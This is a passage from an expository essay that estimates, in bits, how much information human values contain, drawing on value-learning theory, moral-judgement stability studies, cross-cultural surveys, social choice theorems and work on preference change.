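Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so any pair that explains the policy contains all the information in it:

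K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

Building the empty-reward pair from the policy takes only a short instruction ("output π, whatever the reward"). If p_π is the planner that follows this instruction,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂

Suppose her policy takes a million bits to describe and each constant is 200 bits. Then no explanation can be shorter than 999,800 bits, and the empty-reward pair needs at most 1,000,200. The sensible explanation can therefore be at most 400 bits shorter than the empty-reward pair. The same reasoning applies to the maximizer and the minimizer.

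A separate problem arises if we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible pair and have the planner reverse the signs again before it starts. The behaviour is unchanged, but the new pair implies that the woman hates getting up early and gets what she wants when she lapses at six o'clock. The two minus signs add a handful of bits to the description, so we can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by preferring short descriptions.

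Armstrong and Mindermann accept that all this assumes a programming language that nobody has designed to favour the sensible pair. They also check complexity measures that penalize long running times, and the empty-reward pair is still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but other absurd pairs could still meet that requirement.

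They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far each action falls short of the best one. One experiment they cite shows anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. The last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of the effect for each good, whereas an absurd pair doesn't, because it contains either no mistakes or the same total mistake at every step.

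The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If a brain contains something like goals and a process that plans for them, the shortest program for its behaviour may well work the same way, and the sensible pair would then be about as short as the policy. But the absurd pairs would be about as short too, so we still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

### What could break the tie

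People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These beliefs don't come from observation alone. One might be that people who complain every evening about having overslept did not want to oversleep.

These assumptions could be very short. Choosing between a reward function and its negative takes one bit. But that bit can't come from behaviour, so even an AI with a complete record of someone's behaviour needs extra information to find the target. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect it needs a lot, because judgements of rationality vary so much. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais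 paradox, a puzzle about choosing between lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

Evidence from inside the head could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice in a poker game, holding a full house that beats everything Bob could have except four tens. The odds favour her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. The algorithms behind the call differ, so anyone who could read hers would know what she wanted. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, whereas if she wants to seduce Bob, she estimates it from his manner and calls if it is below half.

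Brain activity isn't labelled the way variables in a program are, so to read Alice's motive from her neurons, a scientist would first have to establish which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. That is a hard research problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only about behaviour. It proves that behaviour alone can't reveal what Alice wants, and leaves open whether there is a fact about what she wants.

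### Answers that change within a week

Another reason for doubt is that people can give different answers when asked the same question twice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to remember. On average, 49 per cent of ratings changed. Fourteen per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way, and these reversals averaged 3.6 points. The reversal rate ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas. Still, 46 per cent of participants never reversed a rating.

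To test whether people had changed their ratings because they had thought the dilemmas over, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round. A considered change of mind ought to last, but the odds of reversing a rating in the third round were about five times as high for people who had already reversed it between the first two. Participants who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about 19 per cent of reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that some of the movement may be measurement error, since people may not take an online dilemma as seriously as a real one.

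In the larger of the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants made 60 choices per session about which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order on screen. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

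Three of the repeated choices were easy, and people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three were hard. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more. On the hard choices, people gave their usual answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Random answers would score a little over 50 per cent, because the measure counts whichever patient a person picks more often. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

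Carelessness doesn't explain this inconsistency well. On the hard choices, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. People tended to be less consistent the closer the decision was. To measure closeness, Boerstler and colleagues used all of a person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to years of life, waiting time and so on, then scored both patients with those weights and compared the scores.

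They also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions across 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. For the same person, predictions from different sessions matched on 80 per cent of pairs on average. An imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule without error scored only 89 per cent on the same test, so more than half of the apparent disagreement could come from fitting a model to 60 answers.

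Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found that participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Some seemed to consider fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, while others fluctuated with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow a person who has reconsidered and ignore one who is merely tired, but choices alone often don't show why someone's answer changed. They ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither.

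None of this shows that people lack values. A person with a definite but very slight preference will waver if their attention drifts, and so will a person with no settled preference, so repeated questions can't easily separate the two. But they do show that a count based on one day's answers will be too high. Suppose a man's real inclination is to favour the first patient on 86 per cent of occasions. Recording his answer on a particular day then takes another 0.58 bits on average, and those bits describe that day's variation rather than his values.

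Anchoring suggests something stronger, that people sometimes make up an answer when asked. If the digits of a social security number can shift what a shopper will pay for a bottle of wine, the shopper probably had no exact price in mind. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a finding that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. These effects matter most for strength of preference. Utilities for the ten outcomes took about 86 bits to three decimal places, but if a person's utilities are steady only to one decimal place, only about 33 of those bits describe the person.

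### Counting a ranking with gaps

A person's order of preference can have gaps too. Suppose a woman's ranking of the ten outcomes falls into five pairs. She is sure that she prefers A and B to C and D, C and D to E and F, and so on down to I and J. Within each pair, she would put one outcome first on some days and the other first on other days, and no fact about her makes either order the true one.

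Each of the five pairs could go either way, so 2⁵ = 32 complete rankings fit her equally well. The number of possibilities that differ in some way she cares about is

10! / 2⁵ = 3,628,800 / 32 = 113,400

Suppose a person ranks ten outcomes in five pairs and has no preference between the two outcomes in each pair. There are 113,400 possible rankings of this kind, so specifying hers takes log₂ 113,400 ≈ 16.8 bits. A survey that made her rank all ten outcomes without ties would record 21.8 bits. The extra 5 bits would not describe any preference she has, and they might well be different if she took the survey again next week.

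A gap is different from a tie. If she were exactly indifferent between A and B, that would be a definite fact about her, and she would presumably accept a coin toss. With a gap, there may be no such fact. She might refuse the coin toss and ask for more time. Whether more time would settle the matter is a question about reflection.

Describing her values completely takes more information than giving an AI a ranking she couldn't fault. The figure of 16.8 bits is for a reader who already knows that the ranking comes in pairs. A list of ten can be cut into consecutive groups in 2⁹ ways, so a reader who didn't know where the gaps fell would need up to 9 more bits, and the full description would be longer than that of a ranking without gaps. An AI that only has to act on an acceptable ranking doesn't need those 9 bits, because any of the 32 acceptable rankings will do.

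The argument from bits to danger depends on how likely an AI is to guess an acceptable ranking. With ten outcomes, the gaps raise the chance that a random guess will be good enough from one in 3,628,800 to one in 113,400, which is a big improvement. For a large target, the improvement is negligible. If the same share of an 8,000-bit target were empty, about 6,160 bits would remain, and the chance of guessing them would still be around 1 in 10¹⁸⁵⁰. Gaps would have to take up nearly the whole target to give an AI that guesses at random a realistic chance of success.

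### Values about things in a person's own model

The labels A to J stand for descriptions of possible futures, and those descriptions use the person's own concepts. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this is a basic difficulty for any AI that tries to learn values.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that the news ignores. The person sees nothing wrong in the pictures and ranks that world as high as the others. An AI that learned from such rankings might conclude that people mind genocide only when it gets into the news. But the person cares about the killing even if they never hear of it. Values concern the actual state of the world, including parts a person will never see.

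A person's values concern things as that person understands them. People receive light and infer a tree from it, and a quantity that a model infers without observing it is called a latent variable. Wentworth claims that the inputs to human values are mostly latent variables in people's own models of the world. Some of these variables may not correspond to anything real. A man who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to *be* happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy him. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for him.

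The AI has to use either the man's model of the world or its own. His model will lead it to make bad predictions, but its own may leave out some of the things he cares about. The AI can't recover these from his behaviour, even if he reasons perfectly, because his choices reveal only what he believes about the things he can affect. They don't show how much he values the happiness of strangers whose lives he will never affect. This problem would remain even if everybody were rational, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's, which depends on not knowing how irrational a person is.

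To count the bits, we need a description of the target that either includes the person's concepts or borrows them, as a pointer does. An AI can often borrow them. Wentworth points out that "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that an alien with a very different view of the world could find it too, because it is useful for prediction. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about trees and can probably match most everyday concepts. The man's concern for ghosts is different because ghosts don't exist. The bits that record how much he cares about them are definite as a description of him, but as an instruction to an AI they don't favour any real future over another. What he would care about if he stopped believing in ghosts is again a question about reflection.

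### Values as a summary of reward signals

Given the pointers problem, a sceptic can say that "what this man really values" refers to nothing. Wentworth and David Lorell answer the sceptic in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. Harry Potter does not exist, but there are facts about him, and readers can learn new ones. He counts as a thing because many books and films are much easier to predict and compress when treated as depictions of one boy. Wentworth and Lorell argue that values are real in the same way. In their view, the brain treats reward signals as evidence about what it values, and a person's values exist to the extent that one consistent valuation gives a compact account of those signals.

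Description length can express this idea. Let r be a record of someone's reward signals and V a valuation. Then V is worth positing if

length(V) + length(r given V) < length(r without any valuation)

Suppose the record takes a million bits by itself, a valuation takes 50,000 bits, and the record takes 600,000 bits given the valuation. The total with the valuation is 650,000 bits, which saves 350,000. Wentworth and Lorell grant that whether any valuation compresses the signals is an empirical matter. If none did, the sceptic would be right.

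The same test could measure how much information the values contain. A detail belongs in the valuation only if it saves more bits in describing the signals than it takes to state, so a 20-bit detail would be included if it saved 100 bits but not if it saved 5. For a given record and language, this gives a definite number of bits. It also gives a principled way to leave gaps, since a preference between A and B that doesn't help account for the signals would be left out. The number would probably rise with a longer record, because more details would then pass the test.

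The test also separates a change in values from a discovery about them. Someone who thinks they want power may find that they recoil from trampling on others to get it. If they would have recoiled at any earlier time, their values stayed the same and they had been wrong about what they valued. In the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, one reader describes rats that dislike salt until they are starved of it and then like it. The reader would rather say that the rats always valued a healthy balance than that their values flipped. According to the reply, compression settles the question. If one valuation that refers to balance is shorter than two valuations and a switch between them, the rats' values never changed.

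Drugs are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal, like a television whose screen goes half blue. A commenter objects that some people say they love the drug and plan to take it again, while others call it an intrusion on what they really want. In the commenter's view, these people differ in how they feel about themselves as drug-takers, and the signal can't be used to tell which of them is right.

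Armstrong and Mindermann's negation trick also works here. A valuation and its exact opposite compress the signals equally well if, in the second case, we read a strong reward signal as a sign of something bad. The usual reading, which nearly everyone would choose, rests on an assumption about what reward signals mean. That assumption supplies the one bit missing from the record of signals.

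## One person's values and humanity's values

Even if everyone alive had a ranking of the ten outcomes A to J without the gaps and wavering that real people show, "humanity's values" could still mean at least five things. The largest of these takes billions of times as many bits to specify as the smallest.

### Five meanings and their sizes

The most literal meaning is a list of everyone's values, person by person. One ranking takes log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.79 bits. If people's rankings are independent, so that knowing some of them is no help in guessing the others, a list for 8.2 billion people takes

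8.2 × 10⁹ × 21.79 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹¹ bits

or about 22 gigabytes.

Anyone who doesn't care who holds which ranking can drop the names and keep the distribution, a table giving the number of people with each ranking. It has k = 3,628,800 rows, and its entries add up to N = 8.2 billion. To count the possible tables, picture N dots in a line with k − 1 dividers among them. The dots before the first divider are the people with the first ranking, the dots between the first and second dividers are the people with the second, and so on. Each table corresponds to one way of placing the dividers, so the number of tables is

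C(N + k − 1, k − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 45.7 million, which works out at 12.6 bits per row. That is roughly what we should expect, since the average entry is about 2,260 and a number of that size has 12 binary digits. The total of 46 million bits is a maximum, because any pattern in the table would allow a shorter description.

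"Universal human values" usually means the values everyone shares. With ten outcomes, these are the comparisons everyone accepts, such as A over J. They form a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unordered. There are about 6.6 trillion partial rankings of ten items, so specifying one takes up to 42.6 bits. A complete ranking takes fewer because it doesn't have to record which pairs are unordered. If people's rankings were independent, 8.2 billion people would almost certainly agree on no comparisons. Even in a very like-minded population, a single dissenter removes a comparison from the set.

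The values of a typical person, such as the most common ranking, take at most 21.8 bits to specify. An aggregation rule turns many people's values into one collective set, and its output also takes at most 21.8 bits if it is a complete ranking. The two rankings can still differ greatly. Suppose 60 per cent of people shared a ranking that put the enslavement of the other 40 per cent first. That ranking would describe the typical person, but few of us would accept an aggregation rule that produced it.

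| Meaning of "humanity's values" | Bits for ten outcomes | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|
| A list of everyone's rankings | About 1.8 × 10¹¹ if they are independent | Doubles |
| The distribution of rankings | At most 46 million | Adds about 3.6 million to the maximum |
| The comparisons everyone accepts | At most 42.6 | Leaves the maximum unchanged |
| A typical person's ranking | At most 21.8 | Leaves the maximum unchanged |
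| The ranking an aggregation rule delivers | At most 21.8 | Leaves the maximum unchanged |

An AI with the whole list would know exactly how people disagree about A and B, but not which to bring about. The list and the distribution are evidence from which someone might work out a target, so 1.8 × 10¹¹ bits is not an estimate of the target's size. The comparisons everyone accepts could guide an AI only until it reached a question on which somebody disagreed.

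### What a second person adds

Real people's values aren't independent of one another. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, the essayist Gwern concludes that turning a generic human brain into a particular person's would take much less information than describing the generic brain itself. A simulation of the brain's neurons and connections might need 8,000 terabytes, but tests of memory suggest that people retain only about 1.4 billion bits (175 megabytes) over 70 years. Much of the brain handles vision and movement, which work similarly in everyone. Intelligence and personality tests produce at most about 100 bits and still predict a good deal about a person's life.

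This evidence concerns whole brains, and tests of what people remember may miss much of what they care about. It does make it likely that most of what one person values is part of a common stock. Let s stand for the shared part and v₁, v₂ and so on for individual people's values. Then, apart from a small constant,

K(v₁, …, v_N) ≤ K(s) + K(v₁ | s) + … + K(v_N | s)

Suppose the shared part takes a million bits and each person adds 1,000. One person's values then take up to 1,001,000 bits, nearly all of them shared. A list of the values of 8.2 billion people takes up to 8.2 × 10¹² bits, and the shared part is about one eight-millionth of that. Repeating the shared part for each person would make the total about a thousand times larger.

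Two commenters on LessWrong argued about this in 2010. One thought that human values would be fairly easy to approximate, partly because people and the machine would live in the same world, so nobody would have to describe the environment. The other replied that sharing makes it easier to add a second person's values once the first person's are stored, but doesn't shorten the description of the first. The reply is correct, because a million copies of *War and Peace* compress to barely more bits than one copy, but the novel is still long. Evidence that people are alike helps us estimate the size of the list, but it helps very little with the size of K(s), which is what Yudkowsky's thesis is mostly about.

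### Measuring the personal part

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured the personal part for several kinds of survey answer in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They trained a language model to predict people's answers, first from the question alone and then from the question plus some information about the person. An answer takes fewer bits to record when the model assigns it a higher probability. If adding information about the person lowers the average number of bits, the size of the drop measures how much useful information it contained.

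One of Sorensen and colleagues' data sets holds the answers of about 10,000 Americans to 77 questions of political and social opinion. A model given only the question needed 1.42 bits per answer on average, or about 110 bits for one person's answers to all 77. When the model was also given up to 32 of the person's other answers, the average fell to 1.20 bits. This saved only 0.23 bits per answer, and the share of answers predicted correctly rose from 52 to 62 per cent. (Sorensen and colleagues report these figures in nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.)

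The first eight answers saved 0.17 bits, and raising the limit from 8 to 32 saved only another 0.06. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* predicted that the savings would level off like this if people's values have few dimensions. But most of the uncertainty remained when the curve levelled off. Some of it is probably wavering, like that of the people who gave inconsistent answers about kidney patients, and some may be stable values that a fairly small model failed to detect, but the curve alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

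Sorensen and colleagues also had a larger model summarize each person's answers as a "value profile", a short list in plain English of what the person seems to care about. On the four largest data sets, the profiles kept between 71 and 94 per cent of the useful information in the answers. They then grouped people and gave each group one profile. For the opinion survey, eight groups kept 77 per cent of that information. Stating which of the eight groups someone belongs to takes three bits, and this label saved 0.17 bits per answer, or about 13 bits over 77 questions. The label saves more bits than it takes, so it is worth including by the compression test that Wentworth and Lorell apply to reward signals. A reader also needs the eight profiles, but one copy is enough for all 10,000 people.

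Other judgements fit less neatly into groups. Eight groups kept 93 per cent of the information about which chatbot conversations people found toxic, but only 46 per cent for hate speech. In both cases demographic facts such as age, sex and race were nearly useless. Another data set treats each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties as a separate person giving moral verdicts, and eight groups kept only 23 per cent of the information in it. This fits the idea that people fall into a few political camps while the things they value are many and hard to reduce to one another.

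All these surveys measure people's values at particular moments, which exaggerates the lasting differences between people. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analyses about 10,900 people over 11 years and finds that only around half of the variation in their values was between people, while the rest was between the same person's answers at different times.

### Differences between countries

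Most cross-national research on values uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has ten broad types of value, including benevolence, security, tradition and power. People rate how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. Specifying one ranking of the ten types from scratch takes 21.8 bits, the same as for the ten outcomes.

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average ratings from 63 nations. In broadly representative samples from 13 of them, the average order was benevolence, self-direction and universalism (these two tied), security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Schoolteachers from 56 nations produced the same order, except that they split the tie and swapped stimulation with tradition. If we know the first order and that one pair of neighbours changed places, identifying which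 of the nine pairs it was takes only 3.2 bits. Students from 54 nations differed by ranking achievement two places higher. There are 81 ways to move one item in a list of ten, so specifying this change takes 6.3 bits. Once we have one group's average order, then, describing another's takes few additional bits.

The main exception was Africa, where the average person in every sample of black teachers and students put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi note that the data from a few of these samples were unreliable, but the pattern was consistent across them.

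An average can also describe a country badly, since people who disagree strongly may cancel out. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object to describing a culture by its average individual because averages don't capture which values go together within individuals. They recommend describing the distribution instead, by counting how often particular priorities occur.

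A person's country predicts little about their values. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites that study for the finding that country accounts on average for only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in values between individuals.

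We can turn those percentages into bits if we assume that scores follow a bell curve of the same width in every country. When country explains a share R² of the variation, knowing it saves

½ log₂ (1 / (1 − R²))

bits for each score. That is 0.015 bits at 2 per cent and 0.09 bits at 12 per cent. If the ten scores were independent, a person's nationality would reveal less than one bit about all of them together. By comparison, naming one country out of 195 takes 7.6 bits.

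The answers people give about their values can be similar across two countries even when individuals disagree. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared groups by nation, sex, age, income, education and religion on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten types, and found that two groups' answers overlapped by more than 90 per cent on average. But if half the people in each of two countries favoured a policy and half opposed it, the countries' answers would overlap completely, and two people chosen at random would still disagree half the time.

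These studies also compare labels, and people may agree on a label while disagreeing about what it covers. Hanel, Maio and colleagues report that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less strongly. In their own research, students in Brazil, India and Britain described situations in which each of 23 values mattered, and the typical situations often differed between countries. The values themselves may still be the same, since participants in a follow-up could usually match a behaviour to the right value even when the example came from another country. But the Turkish case is a disagreement about what equality requires, and a 21.8-bit ranking of value types would not include it.

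### Majorities that run in a circle

However alike people are, they disagree about something, and an AI that has to act will need a way to settle it. Majority vote is the obvious candidate. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rank three outcomes as follows:

- Ann: A, then B, then C
- Ben: B, then C, then A
- Cara: C, then A, then B

Ann, Ben and Cara each have a consistent ranking of three outcomes, A, B and C. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. The group has no best outcome, because for each outcome there is another that a two-to-one majority prefers.

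A majority can go either way on each of the three pairs of outcomes, which gives 2³ = 8 possible results. Six of them are rankings and two are circles. If each voter picked a ranking at random, a circle would turn up on average once in 18 votes. Circles can't occur when the outcomes lie along a single line, such as from left to right in politics, and everyone likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite. But an AI would face choices about many things at once, and these are unlikely to all fit on one line.

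In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority vote. Take any rule that turns every possible combination of individual rankings, over three or more outcomes, into one collective ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, and not on where they place C.
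- No single person's preferences decide the collective ranking whatever everyone else wants.

Every rule therefore violates at least one of the conditions. The Borda count, which awards points for position, violates the second. Suppose three people rank the outcomes A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. Now suppose the two people move C to last place. A then has 8 points and B has 7, so A overtakes B although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

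In the original vote, three of the five people preferred A to B, so majority rule gives the order A, B, C, while the Borda count gives B, A, C. Each is a complete ranking of three outcomes and takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits to specify. The theorem shows that no rule has all the properties that might have made it the obvious choice. But anyone who picks a rule that always produces a ranking gets a definite target with a definite size, so the theorem doesn't imply that humanity has no collective values.

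### Weights that preferences do not supply

Rankings leave out strength of preference. With utility functions there is more to work with, and a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 is much more encouraging than Arrow's. Harsanyi assumed that each individual, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between lotteries in the way that decision theory requires. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs (plus a constant that makes no difference):

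U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_N u_N

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, we can take the weights to be positive. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and people's preferences can't either.

The traveller who likes Cardiff best shows why, since utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff fit that traveller as well as 1, 4 and 5 do. Suppose a companion has utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 1/2 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff, and the two must travel together. Giving each of them a weight of 1 produces these totals:

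| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First traveller on the 0 to 1 scale | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| First traveller on the 1 to 5 scale | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

The two travellers go to Bangkok in the first case and to Cardiff in the second, although neither traveller's preferences have changed. We would never learn which scale to use by watching each of them choose for themselves, however long we watched.

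A common remedy is to score each person's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. This makes the sum definite, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If the worst outcome for one man is losing his life and the worst for another is losing a parking space, the two losses count the same. Evidence about suffering, perhaps from brain scans, might give better comparisons, but it can't establish that equal suffering should count equally, so someone would still have to decide that.

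Specifying how much weight each person's values get can take almost any number of bits. A separate 10-bit weight for each of 8.2 billion people would take 82 billion bits, while the rule "put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 and add" takes one line of code. Even a rule that short can have a very large effect on what the target is.

### How long a collective target can be

Once a rule is fixed, there is a simple limit on the length of the target it delivers:

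K(target) ≤ K(list of everyone's values) + K(rule) + c

As with a generator of values and a person's experience, one program can contain both the list and the rule and apply the rule to the list. If the rule ignores people's names, the distribution can replace the list, which lowers the limit in the ten-outcome example from about 1.8 × 10¹¹ bits to 46 million bits, plus the length of the rule.

The true figure in that example is at most 21.8 bits, so the limit can be extremely loose. Some rules discard nearly all the information about people's values, and "Rank the outcomes alphabetically" uses none of it. A dictatorship keeps only one person's values, and identifying that person among 8.2 billion takes 33 bits.

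Most acceptable rules for combining people's values would respect unanimity. If everybody prefers real relationships to convincing fakes, the target must rank real relationships higher too. It therefore can't be shorter than the shortest set of values that agrees with every unanimous judgement. If Yudkowsky is right that the values people share are long and irregular, the collective target will be too, whether the rule is a majority vote, a points system or a weighted sum. Disagreement between people makes the target ambiguous, but gives little reason to think it is small.

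Choosing the rule is a moral decision. In the vote between A and B, we knew all five people's rankings without error, and majority rule and the Borda count still gave different winners. More facts about those rankings wouldn't settle which rule to use, although better instruments can settle a dispute about the mass of a planet. Somebody has to judge whether a narrow majority should beat a broadly acceptable compromise.

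We need similar judgements to decide who is on the list. Children have preferences but can't vote, and people who haven't been born yet have no preferences or votes. Some people on the list have spiteful preferences, which we might not want to count. We could ask everyone which rule they favour, but we would need another rule to combine their answers. The shortest rule isn't a sensible default either, since making whoever comes first on the list a dictator is about as short as a rule can be. Whether people would agree more after reflection and whether a fair procedure could itself serve as the target are separate questions.

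### The cost of reaching agreement

People might instead talk until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower bound on how much communication that can take. This bound is easy to mistake for an estimate of how large human values are, because it is in bits and grows with the number of values.

The model has N agents, who may be people or AIs, and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different private information, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages until any two agents' expected scores for every objective very probably differ by no more than ε.

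*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, names the agents Alice, a human, and Rob, a robot. Alice might begin by announcing the score she expects. Rob knows how she reasons, so he rules out every state in which she would have announced something else, then works out a new expected score and announces it. Alice does the same with his message, and they continue until their expected scores are close enough.

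Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible way of communicating needs at least a constant times

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, and no amount of computing power helps. To get a sense of scale, take the constant to be 1, although the theorem doesn't specify it. For 8.2 billion agents and ten objectives, with ε at 0.01, the formula gives about 4.5 × 10²¹ bits. That is 25 billion times as many as the list of everyone's rankings takes. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the cost of agreement, but it only doubles the list and doesn't affect the maximum length of a collective ranking at all.

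The bound measures how much agents must communicate to agree, not how long a description of their values would be. Two agents who already agree have nothing to tell each other, even if describing their shared objective takes a million bits. An objective that fits on one line, such as the fraction of patients who survive an epidemic, could still require a very long conversation if the agents believe different things about medicine. A stronger version of the bound, for agents who shift their beliefs only gradually, adds a term that grows with the number of possible states and with ν, the distance between the agents' starting beliefs. In another of Nayebi's calculations, two agents with limited computing power share a single objective and the same starting beliefs and need only very rough agreement, yet the method might still take about 10 to the power 10¹³ steps. Having too many values can't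 explain that number, since there is only one objective.

It is also a worst-case result. It shows that hard cases exist, but not whether real people trying to agree on their actual values are among them. A vote avoids the difficulty because voters don't have to end up believing the same thing. Collecting a ranking of the ten outcomes from every living person would take at most 1.8 × 10¹¹ bits, the size of the list.

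Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that people should settle on a small set of objectives they can agree on. The advice is sensible if AI developers need everyone to agree, since each extra objective adds to the work of reaching agreement. But "intractable" is too strong a word for the formula alone, in which the work grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. The work becomes unmanageable when there are exponentially many objectives or agents, as Nayebi also says. The theorem takes M as given, so it can't be used to determine how many values people have.

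## Values that change over time

Even if everyone agreed on one ranking of the ten outcomes today, they might agree on a different one by 2050. Whether an AI would then have a new target depends on why the ranking changed.

### Changes that reveal the target and changes that replace it

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) names five sources of change in people's preferences: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition.

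Changes that come from learning are the easiest to handle. Suppose a woman prefers outcome A to outcome B until she learns that A includes a famine. She then prefers B, but she cared about famines all along, and an AI that knew about this one could have predicted her change of mind. In such cases, an AI could aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the idea might extend to reflection, where the AI would work out what people would come to want if they thought harder. Both proposals assume that the target already exists and that people are only finding out what it is.

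Volition, adaptation and drift don't fit that assumption. Someone may practise an art form to appreciate it more (volition). A person with few opportunities may stop wanting what they can't have (adaptation). Tastes may also shift over twenty years for no reason anyone can name (drift). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the new preferences are more informed or more rational than the old ones, so these changes replace one target with another rather than correct a mistake about the same target.

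One event can both reveal a person's values and change them. New parents learn what looking after a baby involves, and they also come to love a particular child. Wentworth and Lorell's test for discovered values asks whether the person would have reacted the same way at any earlier time. This separates discovery from change in principle, but nobody can go back and ask the earlier person.

Learning doesn't change the number of bits, because what the woman cares about takes as long to describe after she hears of the famine as before. If values are replaced, there are at least two sets to describe, and someone has to decide which to measure.

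### One date, a whole path and a rule

Write v₀ for a person's ranking this year, v₁ for next year's, and so on. "Her values" could mean the ranking at one date, the whole path from v₀ to v₅₀, or the rule F by which each year's ranking leads to the next:

vₜ₊₁ = F(vₜ, eₜ)

Here eₜ stands for what happens to her in year t.

Suppose two neighbouring items in her ranking swap places each year for 50 years. The starting ranking takes 21.8 bits. Identifying which of the nine neighbouring pairs swapped takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits a year, or 158.5 bits over 50 years. The full history therefore takes about 180 bits, while her ranking in any one year still takes at most 21.8.

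The rule can be much shorter than the path or much longer. "Swap the first pair this year, the second pair next year, and so on down the list" can be written in one line of code, and together with the starting ranking it produces the whole path. A rule with no pattern would need a table that gives the next swap for each of the 3,628,800 rankings, which takes about 11.5 million bits. If the swaps depend on events, computing the path also requires a record of those events, just as computing an adult's values from the generator requires a record of their childhood.

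An AI that acts in a single year needs only that year's ranking, so 180 bits is not an estimate of the target's size. An AI that works for her for 50 years has to keep up with changes in her ranking, but it doesn't need to know them in advance if it can ask her. The pointer "Do what she wants at the time" is short however her ranking changes.

### How fast values change

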